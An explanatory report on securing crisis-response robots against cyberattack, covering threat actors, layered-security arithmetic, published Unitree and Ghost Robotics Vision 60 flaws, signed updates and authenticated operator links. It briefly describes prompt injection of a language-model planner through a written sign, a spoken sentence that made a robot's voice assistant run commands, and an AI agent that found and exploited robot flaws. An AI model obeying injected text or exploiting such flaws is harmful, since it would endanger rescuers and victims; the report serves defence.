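# Securing autonomous crisis-response robots against cyberattack

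## Crisis-response robots, their attackers and the idea of layered security

A crisis-response robot is a ground, air or water robot that fire brigades, police forces, bomb squads and search-and-rescue teams use to search, inspect, carry things or relay communications. They send it where they would rather not send a person, such as into rubble, smoke, floodwater or a room with an armed man in it. IEEE's overview *Rescue robots* dates the practical use of these robots to September 2001, when researchers put ground robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center, and counts more than 50 documented disaster responses since then. Each robot is also a computer on a network, and an outsider who gains access to that computer or feeds its sensors false input may be able to watch through the robot, stop it or steer it.

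### What the robots do and how much they decide

Responders want to "start remote and stay remote", according to *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, a project page from NIST, a US standards institute that designs tests for emergency response robots. In most deployments, a person still drives the robot.

After two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026, a team from Carnegie Mellon University searched collapsed buildings in the city of La Guaira with snake robots, jointed machines about 1.2 metres long with a camera in the head. Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* reports that a person steers the robot with a video-game controller, software works out how each body segment should bend, and a cable connects the robot to a control box that holds the battery. The team worked from 30 June to 3 July and found no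 survivors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*. The robots could still rule places out. In one building, where dogs had found nobody but infrared cameras had pointed to a possible person, a robot went 4.5 to 6 metres into an opening and its video showed nobody there, alive or dead, according to Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026).

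Kyiv's rescue service uses heavier machines, including one that lifts vehicles out of the way. UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* describes rescuers working under the constant threat of a second strike on the same site. The service's robotics and drone team was new in April 2025, and its head, Inna Kovtun, calls the robots a support tool that will never replace people.

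Police drones are far more common. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies held the federal waivers needed to automate drone flights and send a drone to a call ahead of officers, according to Techdirt's *drone as first responder*, though an agency with a waiver may not be running a programme. Pilots also fly small drones through houses and crawl spaces before officers go in. Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs*, a vendor-sponsored collection of incidents, describes a drone carrying a life jacket across floodwater to a stranded driver.

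Crisis-response robots increasingly handle their own movement while a person sets the goals. This is mainly because collapsed concrete blocks radio, mobile-phone and satellite signals, so a robot that needs constant steering is useless in the places that matter most. The shift also changes what an attacker has to do. Attacking a joystick-controlled robot requires breaking the link or fooling the person watching the video, whereas a robot that picks its own route can go wrong because of a false sensor reading that no person sees.

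### An example robot

Suppose a fire brigade sends a suitcase-sized tracked robot into the ground floor of a collapsed apartment block. The operator controls it with a tablet from outside the danger zone. Because the concrete blocks radio, a small drone hovers over a gap in the roof and relays messages between the tablet and the robot. The whole connection, which carries commands to the robot and returns video and status, is called the operator link.

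The robot has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a satellite positioning receiver, which is useful mainly on the way in. Its main computer runs a person detector that marks possible survivors in the video. The detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A planner chooses the route. Motor controllers turn the planner's speed commands into current for the tracks, and each runs firmware, the software stored on a device to operate its hardware. The programs on the main computer exchange messages through ROS 2, the second version of the open-source Robot Operating System, which commonly relies on a messaging standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service).

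A single command passes through nearly all of these components. The operator taps a spot on the map, and the tablet sends the request to the drone, which passes it to the robot's radio. The planner compares the request with a map it builds from lidar data, then sends speeds to the motor controllers, which report how far the tracks have turned. Meanwhile, the camera sends video to the person detector, and the marked video travels back over the same link.

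The perimeter is every point where something outside the robot system can send it data or commands. It includes the tablet, the relay drone, the radio, any open port on the casing and the server that supplies updates. It also includes the sensors, since light and satellite signals come from outside. A component is one part with its own job, such as the camera, the planner or a motor controller.

### What an emergency changes

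A factory robot works on a fixed network among trained staff, and somebody is responsible for its maintenance. The example robot has little of that. Its network runs on equipment unloaded from a van twenty minutes ago, and the relay drone the search depends on gives strangers another device they could try to connect to.

The equipment also passes between organisations. In La Guaira the Carnegie Mellon team worked with the Red Cross of two countries, a Mexican rescue brigade, volunteers and search teams from around the world. NIST runs its testing programme partly so that commanders in such joint operations can trust an operator from elsewhere. More than 20 of its test methods are now published standards, on matters such as stairs, gravel and radio range, but none of those NIST lists measures how well a robot resists an attack. A commander therefore cannot use them to check the security of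 a borrowed robot, such as who else knows its password.

There is also no time to patch the software. The snake robots and their team were in Miami within 24 hours of the call for help, and nobody wants to install an update that might leave the robot unusable when it arrives. Robots can fall behind on updates even in calmer settings. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) note in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* that industrial robots seldom get regular updates because their owners want them to run without a break.

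In La Guaira, rescue workers and civilians gathered to look at the pictures from the robot's camera. Letting them look is humane, and probably unavoidable when families are waiting, but it puts unvetted people next to the operator's screen and within reach of the equipment.

The largest difference is in what counts as harm. Designers of factory robots treat a stop as the safe outcome. Vuong, Filippoupolitis and colleagues point out in *Physical Indicators of Cyber Attacks Against a Rescue Robot* that the chance of saving lives in a rescue depends on how fast help arrives, so an attacker who merely halts the robot can cause a death. A false picture could also cause one. In the building where dogs and infrared cameras disagreed, rescuers used the robot's video to settle the question. If somebody had replaced that video with footage of an empty gap, the rescuers would have had good reason to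 move on, leaving a living person behind.

### Attackers and what each can reach

Several kinds of attack do not require access to the robot's software. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot pick it up. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Other attacks on the communication link and sensors include denial of service, which makes a system unusable by flooding or blocking it. Attackers can also get in through a login, a port or an update. Which attacks are realistic depends on where the attacker starts.

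| Attacker | Starting point | Within reach on the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | On the street, with a phone or a hobby drone | Unencrypted radio traffic, the camera's field of view, the robot itself if nobody is watching it |
| Criminal | Near the site or online, with published flaws and purchased equipment | The operator link, online accounts, stored video, the agency's office computers |
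| Hostile state | Anywhere, with strong transmitters, specialists and time | All of the above, satellite signals across a whole district, the supplier's own systems |
| Insider | In the agency or a partner agency, with a valid login | The tablet, keys, settings, ports and recordings |
| Compromised supplier | Inside the product before delivery, and again at each update | Firmware, learned components, online services, every robot of the same model |

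A bystander may disrupt a response without meaning any harm. In the summer of 2026, an FBI counter-drone team detected 41 unauthorised drones near wildfires around Spokane, Washington, according to *FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting Wash. Wildfire Response* (2026), a report on the trade site Officer.com. The pilots disrupted the firefighting without hacking any equipment. A criminal usually has a specific aim, such as collecting a ransom or seeing where the police are. A state at war may value a rescue robot's location most, because where a second strike is likely, a live feed shows where the rescuers are.

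Insiders are hard to defend against because most protections are designed to let them in. In a joint operation, they can include anyone who borrowed a tablet days earlier and may still have the login. Vuong and colleagues cite an earlier security assessment of a robot running the original Robot Operating System, which found it vulnerable to insiders and to physical tampering. A compromised supplier may be an honest company whose update server an attacker controls.

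### Attacks on record

A limited search of the news found no case, as of autumn 2026, of an attacker taking control of a robot during an emergency. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an attack could be mistaken for an equipment failure. Such failures were among the routine problems in La Guaira, and a fire brigade whose robot stops in the rubble will suspect the battery or the radio long before an intruder.

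The closest real case is a leak of live video from five San Francisco police drones. In mid-June 2026 two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found the feeds through a public web link that had been open for about six months. The video showed arrests and searches, and the link also exposed location data and the pilots' names and email addresses. SFist's *Five Live SFPD Drone Feeds Were Publicly Available Online for Six Months* (2026), which draws on an investigation by Wired, reports the researchers' view that the software of the manufacturer, Skydio, was not at fault, because the police had created a sharing link with no password and an expiry date a year away. A public database that security researchers use had also indexed the link. The police said that the two had obtained it improperly, and the researchers replied that they had bypassed nothing. The department has since changed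 its sharing permissions and says it has no evidence that anyone else watched, according to World Journal's *舊金山警空中追捕全曝光無人機直播意外流向公開網路*. Nobody is reported to have steered a drone, but the video alone would have been enough to help a suspect hide from a search.

Military drones have a longer record of security incidents than emergency robots. Vuong and colleagues list three: militants in Iraq watched unencrypted drone video with off-the-shelf software, keystroke-recording software infected US drone systems in 2011, and Iran claimed on state television to have hijacked a US drone and landed it intact. The first two incidents involved monitoring rather than control of the drones, and the hijacking is only a claim. Still, the incidents show that people with a motive attack robots in the field. Other public evidence about the security of emergency robots comes from laboratory demonstrations and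 from flaws that researchers have published in commercial robots, including models from Unitree and Ghost Robotics.

### Perimeter, components and layers

Perimeter protection is meant to stop an attacker's messages before the robot acts on them. Its main tool is authentication, which verifies who sent a message or who is connecting. On the example robot, this would mean an operator link that accepts only the brigade's tablet, video encrypted so that nobody else can watch it, covers over unused ports, and updates that install only with the manufacturer's digital signature.

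Component protection limits what attackers can do once they are inside the system. Least privilege gives each user or component only the permissions its job needs, so the person detector may read the camera but may not command the motors. Isolation prevents a component under an attacker's control from reading or changing another. The robot can also compare its sensor readings with its own model's predictions. The difference is called the residual, and a large one indicates a fault or an attack. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, can then take over from the main one.

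Robots need defenses inside the perimeter as well as at it. Zhu and colleagues describe a demonstration on the MiR-100, a factory transport robot that carries up to 250 kg. Its laser scanners report to a separate safety controller, which cuts power to the motors when an obstacle comes too close. The robot's Wi-Fi hotspot and safety controller both used default passwords, and nothing separated the hotspot from the internal network. An attacker within Wi-Fi range could alter the safety program so that the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The emergency stop could fail in the same way. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw, but any robot with a weak perimeter and no internal defenses has the same problem, because a single lapse exposes the whole system, including the components that protect people.

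Even a perfect password would not stop every attack. The insider knows the password, and the supplier already has access to the system. A password also can't protect the camera from misleading images, because the camera has to accept whatever light reaches it. If the planner is a language model, a written sign in view could even act as a command. This is called prompt injection, in which the model receives text or speech as data but follows it as an instruction.

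Protecting components but neglecting the perimeter fails in a different way. An attacker who floods the operator link can stop the robot and cut off the operator's view without altering any component. Components also have good reason to trust one another, but a motor controller that accepts commands only from the genuine planner will still carry out a bad route if the planner is working from a false map.

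Layered security therefore combines the two, arranging several protections so that one failure does not give the attacker the whole robot. How much this helps depends on a piece of arithmetic. Take 1,000 attacks and two layers that each miss 10% of them. If the layers fail for unrelated reasons, the first lets 100 through and the second misses a tenth of those, so 10 attacks succeed, or 1%. In general:

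P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the layers are independent. Suppose instead that both layers check the same secret key, and that the 100 attacks that pass the first layer do so because the attacker has stolen the key. The second layer then misses all 100 too, so the second factor is 100% and the two layers together miss 10% of attacks, the same as one layer alone.

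Most real designs fall somewhere in between. If 50 of the 1,000 attacks use the stolen key, and each layer misses another 50 for reasons of its own, the 50 with the key pass both layers. Of the remaining 950, about 2.6 get through both by chance (950 × 50/950 × 50/950). The total is roughly 53, or 5.3%, which is five times the rate expected if the layers were independent. A third layer that relied on the same key would still let those 50 through. Layers can also share weaknesses other than a key. The MiR-100 had two separate passwords, which looks like two layers, but both were vulnerable because nobody had changed the defaults.

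These percentages are illustrative, and they understate the risk in one respect, because an attacker does not stop after one random attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. A layer that detects failed attempts and blocks the sender is therefore more useful than its miss rate suggests.

Extra layers also block some genuine commands, which matters more in an emergency than in an office. If each layer wrongly refuses one genuine command in a hundred, two independent layers refuse about two in a hundred, and a firefighter locked out of the tablet loses minutes. For the example robot, a few protections that fail for different reasons are better than a long row of logins. These could include a key on the operator link and a speed limit in the motor controllers that no network message can change.

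## Unitree robots: many entry points and shared secrets

Robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree show how a perimeter fails when it has many entry points and several depend on the same secret. Unitree sells four-legged robots, including the Go2 and B2, and humanoids, including the G1 and H1. Nottinghamshire police in the UK have tested a Go2, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that some police departments already use the G1.

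Researchers have published many flaws in Unitree robots, partly because they can afford to buy them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that availability and price are the main reasons researchers study them. A more expensive rescue robot with no published flaws may be safer, or nobody outside the manufacturer may have examined one closely.

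### The entry points

A new robot has no network connection, so the owner's phone sends it a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth, a short-range radio. During this setup, the robot has to accept messages from a device it does not yet recognize. Both of the large attacks described below start at this step. Qu, Xu and Xiao also broke in through LoRa, another radio on the robot, as they describe in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference talk on Unitree's humanoids.

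Attackers can also get in through the local Wi-Fi network. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes a flaw in the G1 EDU, a separate model of the humanoid. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) Anyone on the same network could run commands with root rights, the highest level of permission on a computer. This was possible partly because the robot passed outside messages to its internal programs without checking the sender and kept a key in a file that every user account on the robot could read.

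Some entry points are remote. Unitree's cloud service manages robots over the internet, and Qu and colleagues claim that a flaw in it let them take over any G1 that was online. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that a G1 also sent audio, video, spatial and motor data to outside servers without notifying the user, which for a police force is a leak even without an attack.

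The phone app is also part of the security perimeter. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a colleague ran their own code on a Go2 by altering data that the Android app stores on the phone. They tied the code to a key combination on the robot's handheld controller, so an operator who pressed those keys later would run it again. For the example robot in the collapsed apartment block, the equivalent is a tablet that someone borrows and returns with malicious data added.

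The last two entry points are the voice assistant and firmware updates. The voice assistant contains a language model, and Qu and colleagues got it to run commands with a single spoken sentence. Firmware updates replace the robot's software outright, so they are the most valuable entry point for an attacker who can forge one.

### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that lets someone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a Go2, B2, G1 or H1. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid.

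The robots encrypted their Bluetooth setup messages and checked that the user was genuine, but both protections relied on the same keys. Unitree had written these keys into the firmware, and Makris had already published them in July. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes one such key shared by every G1 and by other Unitree models. Anyone with the keys could pass the user check and then use command injection: they could hide a command in the Wi-Fi details, and the robot would run it with root privileges.

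Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could go much further by planting a hidden program in the startup routine. The program would send data out and stop the owner from installing new firmware, which is the normal fix.

The two researchers also called the attack "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range without human help. The claim is plausible because all the robots held the same keys and accepted the same messages, but restarting a robot does not test whether the attack can spread. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and use their robots.

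Makris and Finisterre had reported the problem to Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris had also tried to warn Nottinghamshire police before publishing, and he says they ignored him. Police forces and fire brigades that own robots need someone who reads such warnings.

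It is hard to tell how far the fixes reached. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes a video in which Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password, about eight months after UniPwn. The repair may have been incomplete, or the robot may have had old firmware because owners do not always update.

### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, the result of about three months of work on the G1 EDU. It describes two routes to root access on the robot's Locomotion PC, the computer that controls the camera, speaker and motors. One is the local-network flaw described above, and the other starts over Bluetooth and requires no pairing.

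Here the weak point was in the cloud. The robot gave its key to any nearby device, encrypted so that only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that this should in theory have been safe. However, the servers decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the account holder owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could log in over Bluetooth and make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He then gained root access through a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software, using information from the first flaw to exploit the second reliably.

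An intruder with that access could watch and listen through the robot, alter its learned components and turn off its collision detection. Laflamme says the robot weighs about 90 pounds (40 kg), enough to injure someone it walks into. The safety functions of the MiR-100 transport robot were exposed in the same way.

Laflamme reproduced the flaws on only four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also showed one G1 attacking another, but only with two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Robot-to-robot spread is therefore possible, but nobody has measured how fast or how far it would go among robots that move around and lose contact.

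The local-network flaw scores 8.7 on the usual ten-point severity scale, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) gives the Bluetooth flaw 7.7. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack as highly complex, which lowers its score. At an emergency, the Bluetooth flaw may well be the greater concern, because a fire brigade can keep strangers off its Wi-Fi, but anyone in the crowd can try to connect to a robot that has its Bluetooth on.

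| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Models | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU |
| Firmware named as affected | 1.4.4 (G1, H1) and 1.1.8 (Go2, B2) | 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 |
| Secret that failed | Keys built into every robot's firmware | A key for the individual robot, which the cloud gave to any account |
| Control gained | Root | Root |
| Spread between robots | Claimed | Shown with two robots in one room |
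| Fix | Unitree announced most fixes on 29 September 2025 | Cloud check from July 2026, firmware 1.5.5.0 from September |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) is the source for the UniPwn versions. It also states that all Unitree models run firmware derived from one codebase, which explains how the same research could cover two humanoids and two robot dogs. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists UniPwn's four CVE numbers, with scores from 4.7 to 8.2.

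Unitree handled the second report much better than the first. In July 2026 its servers began checking ownership before releasing a key, which stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. The company also paid him $5,000 for the two routes. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. When several agencies share a robot, a former partner may still have both.

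The firmware fix is less certain. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later cited Laflamme as saying that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he had not checked this himself. Owners should install that version or a newer one and still keep the robot off shared networks.

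### Why one key opens a whole fleet

If a manufacturer builds the same key into every robot, everyone who buys a robot also buys the key to all the others. Suppose an attacker spends C to buy one robot and extract its key, and the fleet has N robots:

Cost per robot with a shared key = C / N

Cost per robot with separate keys = C

A G1 costs about $20,000. Assuming three months of skilled work costs another $30,000, C is about $50,000. That is $50 per robot if a fleet of 1,000 shares one key, but if each robot has its own key, the attacker gains access only to the one they already own.

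A shared key is also harder to replace than a leaked password. A key in the firmware stays there until each owner installs an update, and rescue teams have reasons to postpone updates. Teams also lose robots in rubble, and a stranger who digs one out may be able to use its key to access every other robot of that model, including those of brigades that were never at the site.

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that every robot lawnmower sold by Hookii stored the same login. That login led them to a company server that still had its default administrator password, and from there they could have sent commands to 267 mowers.

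Separate keys do not protect robots if the server does not limit what each key can access. Each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, a digital proof of identity, but Modern Robotics reports that a certificate taken from one vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found this tested it on two vacuums he had bought, and SharkNinja has since fixed it. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes a similar problem with DJI's vacuums. An engineer named Sammy Azdoufal gained control of about 6,700 of them in February 2026 because DJI's server did not properly check what he was allowed to reach. Neither company's server enforced least privilege, which would have limited each verified user or device to the access it needed.

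### Protections that break the chain

A separate key for each robot would have stopped UniPwn from working across the fleet. The manufacturer would generate a random key for each machine and, ideally, store it in a chip that can use the key but never reveals it. An attacker could still try to get a particular robot's key, but an infected robot would need to get each neighbour's key before infecting it.

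UniBLEed shows why separate keys also need an ownership check. The server checks the account against a register of who owns which robot and rejects the request if they do not match. This works only if the register is correct. When a brigade lends out a robot, someone must add the borrower's account and then remove it when the robot comes back, which is easy to forget at the end of a long deployment.

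Switching radios off by default stops both attacks at the first step. The robot needs Bluetooth for a few minutes during setup, so it could turn the radio on only after somebody presses a button on the casing, and turn it off again soon afterwards. An infected robot would then find no nearby robots with Bluetooth on. This would not have closed the local-network flaw in the G1 EDU, and a team whose tablet breaks could not pair a new one with a robot that is already ten metres inside a building. Carrying a spare tablet, paired in advance, avoids the pairing problem.

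Owners can take some precautions themselves. In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches advised people with Unitree robots to disable Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He also said that owners had to hack the robots to secure them properly. Few fire brigades can or should do that. Buyers have more influence before the sale, and Piacente relays advice to require signed firmware and review public purchasing contracts.

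### Encrypting an update is different from signing it

Unitree encrypts its firmware updates, but a flaw that researchers disclosed in February 2026 shows that this encryption does not protect against forged updates.

A manufacturer encrypts an update M with a secret key K to produce a package E(K, M). The robot decrypts the package with the same key and installs the update. Anyone else who has K can also decrypt the package, change the update to M′, and encrypt it again as E(K, M′). The robot cannot detect the change because the new package decrypts correctly. Encryption keeps the update private only while the key is secret, and once the key leaks, successful decryption is no longer reliable evidence of who made the update.

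To create a digital signature, the manufacturer computes it from the update using a private key. Each robot uses the matching public key to check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that update. If an attacker changes even one character of the update, the check fails. An attacker who extracts the public key from a robot cannot use it to sign updates, so the whole fleet can share this key without the problem described above. The manufacturer must still guard the private key, and an attacker inside the company could still sign a malicious update.

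INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw in Unitree's encryption that could let an attacker obtain the material needed to decrypt updates, alter them, and have the robots trust the result. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling as of 26 February 2026. INCIBE also notes that there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. The remaining known risks are that someone the owner allows to install software, such as a repair shop or reseller, installs an altered update, or that the owner installs one from an untrustworthy source.

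Some products have even less protection. The exoskeleton that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined protected its updates with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum catches accidental damage in transmission, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one. A window-cleaning robot in the same study accepted firmware data without checking for a signature.

Signed updates protect the robot when they are installed, and secure boot repeats the check every time the robot starts. A small program that nobody can change verifies the signature of the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the robot's main software. A hidden program in the startup routine, of the kind Makris described, would fail this check and not load. The robot should then start from a stored, signed copy of its software so that it can still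 respond to the emergency.

Secure boot does not stop an attack on genuine software while it is running. The memory error in UniBLEed was in Unitree's own code, which would have passed any signature check. Restarting the robot would remove the intruder only if the checks cover everything that runs at startup. A dangerous program can also have a genuine signature. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2025) describes how researchers at the security firm Eclypsium turned off all the secure boot checks on Framework laptops, using a signed debugging tool that could change any part of memory. The same could happen on a robot whose manufacturer signs its test tools and forgets to remove them.

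### How common such flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. Its first analysis covers records up to 16 November. Modern Robotics gives these counts:

- Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require touching the hardware.
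- Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- There is confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- The group judges that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety.

These figures count disclosed flaws, not attacks, so a fire brigade cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack is. They also depend on what researchers choose to examine, and researchers tend to favour cheap robots and methods they can use from a desk. This may partly explain why a low share of the flaws require touching the hardware, so that low share is not good evidence that a robot can safely be left unattended at a disaster site. A missing record of a fix is also weak evidence that a flaw remains, since some manufacturers repair flaws without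 announcing it. VicOne, the security firm that helped build the database, sells protection for robots, including fire and rescue robots, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

Still, a striking two thirds of the robot flaws could be exploited without a login. This fits the Unitree cases, where the robot or the server trusted someone without properly identifying them.

### How much skill an attacker needs

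The security firm IOActive reviewed more than a dozen robots in 2017 and found nearly 50 flaws, including network services with no login and unsigned updates. In 2018 its researchers infected two models of SoftBank robot with ransomware, which disrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) argues that the flaws are still the same, and that AI has removed the need for the rare knowledge of robot software and electronics that security firms once assumed an attack required.

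The main evidence is the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, to which IOActive contributed. They gave the names of three consumer robots (the lawnmower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner) to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and runs its own tests. The agent looked for ways to connect to the robots, tested them and, where feasible, wrote working attacks. It found 38 flaws, 30 of which the researchers rated critical or high. They estimate that it was three to five times faster than experts using traditional methods.

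The paper's results only partly support its claim that anyone with such tools can now do what once took months of specialised research. Security professionals guided the agent throughout and stepped in when tests reached the manufacturers' servers, and no beginner took part. The timings were approximate, and there was no controlled comparison. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results, so at least that robot had never needed months. Many of the flaws were simple, such as a Bluetooth connection that accepts commands from any device. By contrast, UniBLEed, which involved a chain of flaws in the robot and the cloud, took a specialist about three months.

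Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Alias Robotics builds the agent and sells robot security, IOActive sells robot security assessments, and the paper proposes defensive AI agents as the remedy. Laflamme, who found UniBLEed, also co-wrote the paper as an outside collaborator of Alias Robotics.

The DJI case is independent of these companies and in some ways more persuasive. Azdoufal was using AI to build an app to drive his own vacuum with a PlayStation controller when he came across 6,700 others by accident. The tools are also improving. Modern Robotics reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's Claude models, given ordinary software and no hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. Anthropic was testing its own product, and none of the software came from a robot, but much of a robot's software is ordinary too. A brigade choosing a robot today should therefore assume that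 bystanders, not just hostile states, can find simple flaws such as a missing login or a shared key.

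## Ghost Robotics Vision 60: an operator link without proof of identity

Unitree's robots checked identity with secrets that leaked, but researchers found that an operator link on the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the US company Ghost Robotics, did not check identity at all. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60 for patrols and reconnaissance. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes how an Australian team ran two early versions at events of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robots that explore tunnels and caves. The team's own computer, mounted on the robot, sent speeds and modes such as "walk" to the robot's control interface. This openness suits rescuers who want to add their own equipment, but only if the robot can verify who is sending the commands.

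### Six published flaws

*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which INCIBE published on 17 October 2025, lists three flaws. A second INCIBE advisory with the same title (2026), published on 27 July 2026, lists three more.

| Flaw | What was missing | What an attacker could do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-41108 | Encryption and authentication on the control link | Pose as the operator's tablet and send any command | 9.2 |
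| CVE-2025-41109 | Authentication on three network ports and a USB-C port | Plug in a device, join the internal network and read the robot's data | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-41110 | Safe handling of login details, which the control app contained | Join the robot's Wi-Fi, log in to its computer and take full control | 7.0 |
| CVE-2026-12989 | A login on the administration page and command interface | Watch the cameras, steer, manage the sensors, trigger the emergency stop | 8.7 |
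| CVE-2026-12990 | Checks on who joins a session that is already running | Join unnoticed, watch the video and partly control the robot | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Cryptographic protection of messages on the local network | Intercept and change messages, disconnect the operator and keep them out | 8.7 |

CVE-2025-41108 is the most serious flaw. An attacker could record genuine traffic between the tablet and the robot, copy it and send commands from another computer. The attack is easier because the robot's protocol builds on MAVLink, a common drone protocol with public documentation. The robot accepts connections over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi, so the attacker might not need to be nearby. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) gives the flaw 9.8 on an older version of the severity scale. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 22 October 2025, according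 to MITRE's *Improper Authentication vulnerability in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025).

CVE-2026-12990 has a lower score, but it could do more harm in a rescue than its score suggests, because the operator would have no reason to suspect anything. With CVE-2026-12991, the operator would notice immediately but be unable to get the robot back.

The scores are only a rough guide. All six measure harm to the robot's own systems and exclude harm to people, such as someone the robot might knock down. INCIBE also seems to have switched the open ports' score with the app's. It classifies the ports as a flaw involving built-in login details and rates the app's login details as usable only by someone with physical access to the robot.

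INCIBE reports no fix for any of the six flaws, and Modern Robotics repeated this for the three newer ones in December 2026, though unannounced fixes are possible here too. The older flaws concern version 0.27.2 of the robot's firmware and the newer ones version 5.5.0 of its app, so an owner cannot tell from the advisories whether a given robot has all six. But CVE-2026-12991 describes much the same gap as CVE-2025-41108, which suggests that the link still lacked proof of identity nine months later.

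*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compares six product lines of four-legged robots and gives the Vision 60 a score of 1 out of 10 for authentication. Spot, from Boston Dynamics, gets 9 because the robot and its controller each prove their identity and every robot has its own keys. The scores reflect one researcher's reading of public documents, which for Spot come largely from its manufacturer. The survey also contradicts itself on whether Spot has any published flaws. Still, Spot is a working product, so an authenticated link is practical on a robot of this kind.

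### How the two ends prove their identity

A sound link starts with mutual authentication, in which the robot and the tablet verify each other. Each device has a private key that never leaves it and a certificate, signed by the fire brigade, that ties the matching public key to a name such as "tablet 4". When the tablet connects, the robot sends it a random number. The tablet signs the number with its private key, and the robot checks the signature using the public key in the certificate. They then swap roles. A recording of an earlier login is useless because the next login uses a different number. The tablet checks the robot because an attacker who could pose as the robot could show the operator false video.

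The devices then agree on a session key, a secret that lasts only until the connection ends. Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets them do this even if a stranger is listening. Both devices use the same prime number p and base g, which are public. The tablet picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, which is the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The robot picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each device raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

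K = (g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p

With p = 23 and g = 5, a tablet with the secret 7 sends 17, a robot with the secret 3 sends 10, and both compute K = 14. The listener sees only 23, 5, 17 and 10. Anyone could find these secrets by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that no known method can find the secrets in a useful time on an ordinary computer. The devices also sign the numbers they exchange, because otherwise an attacker between them could agree on one key with the tablet and another with the robot.

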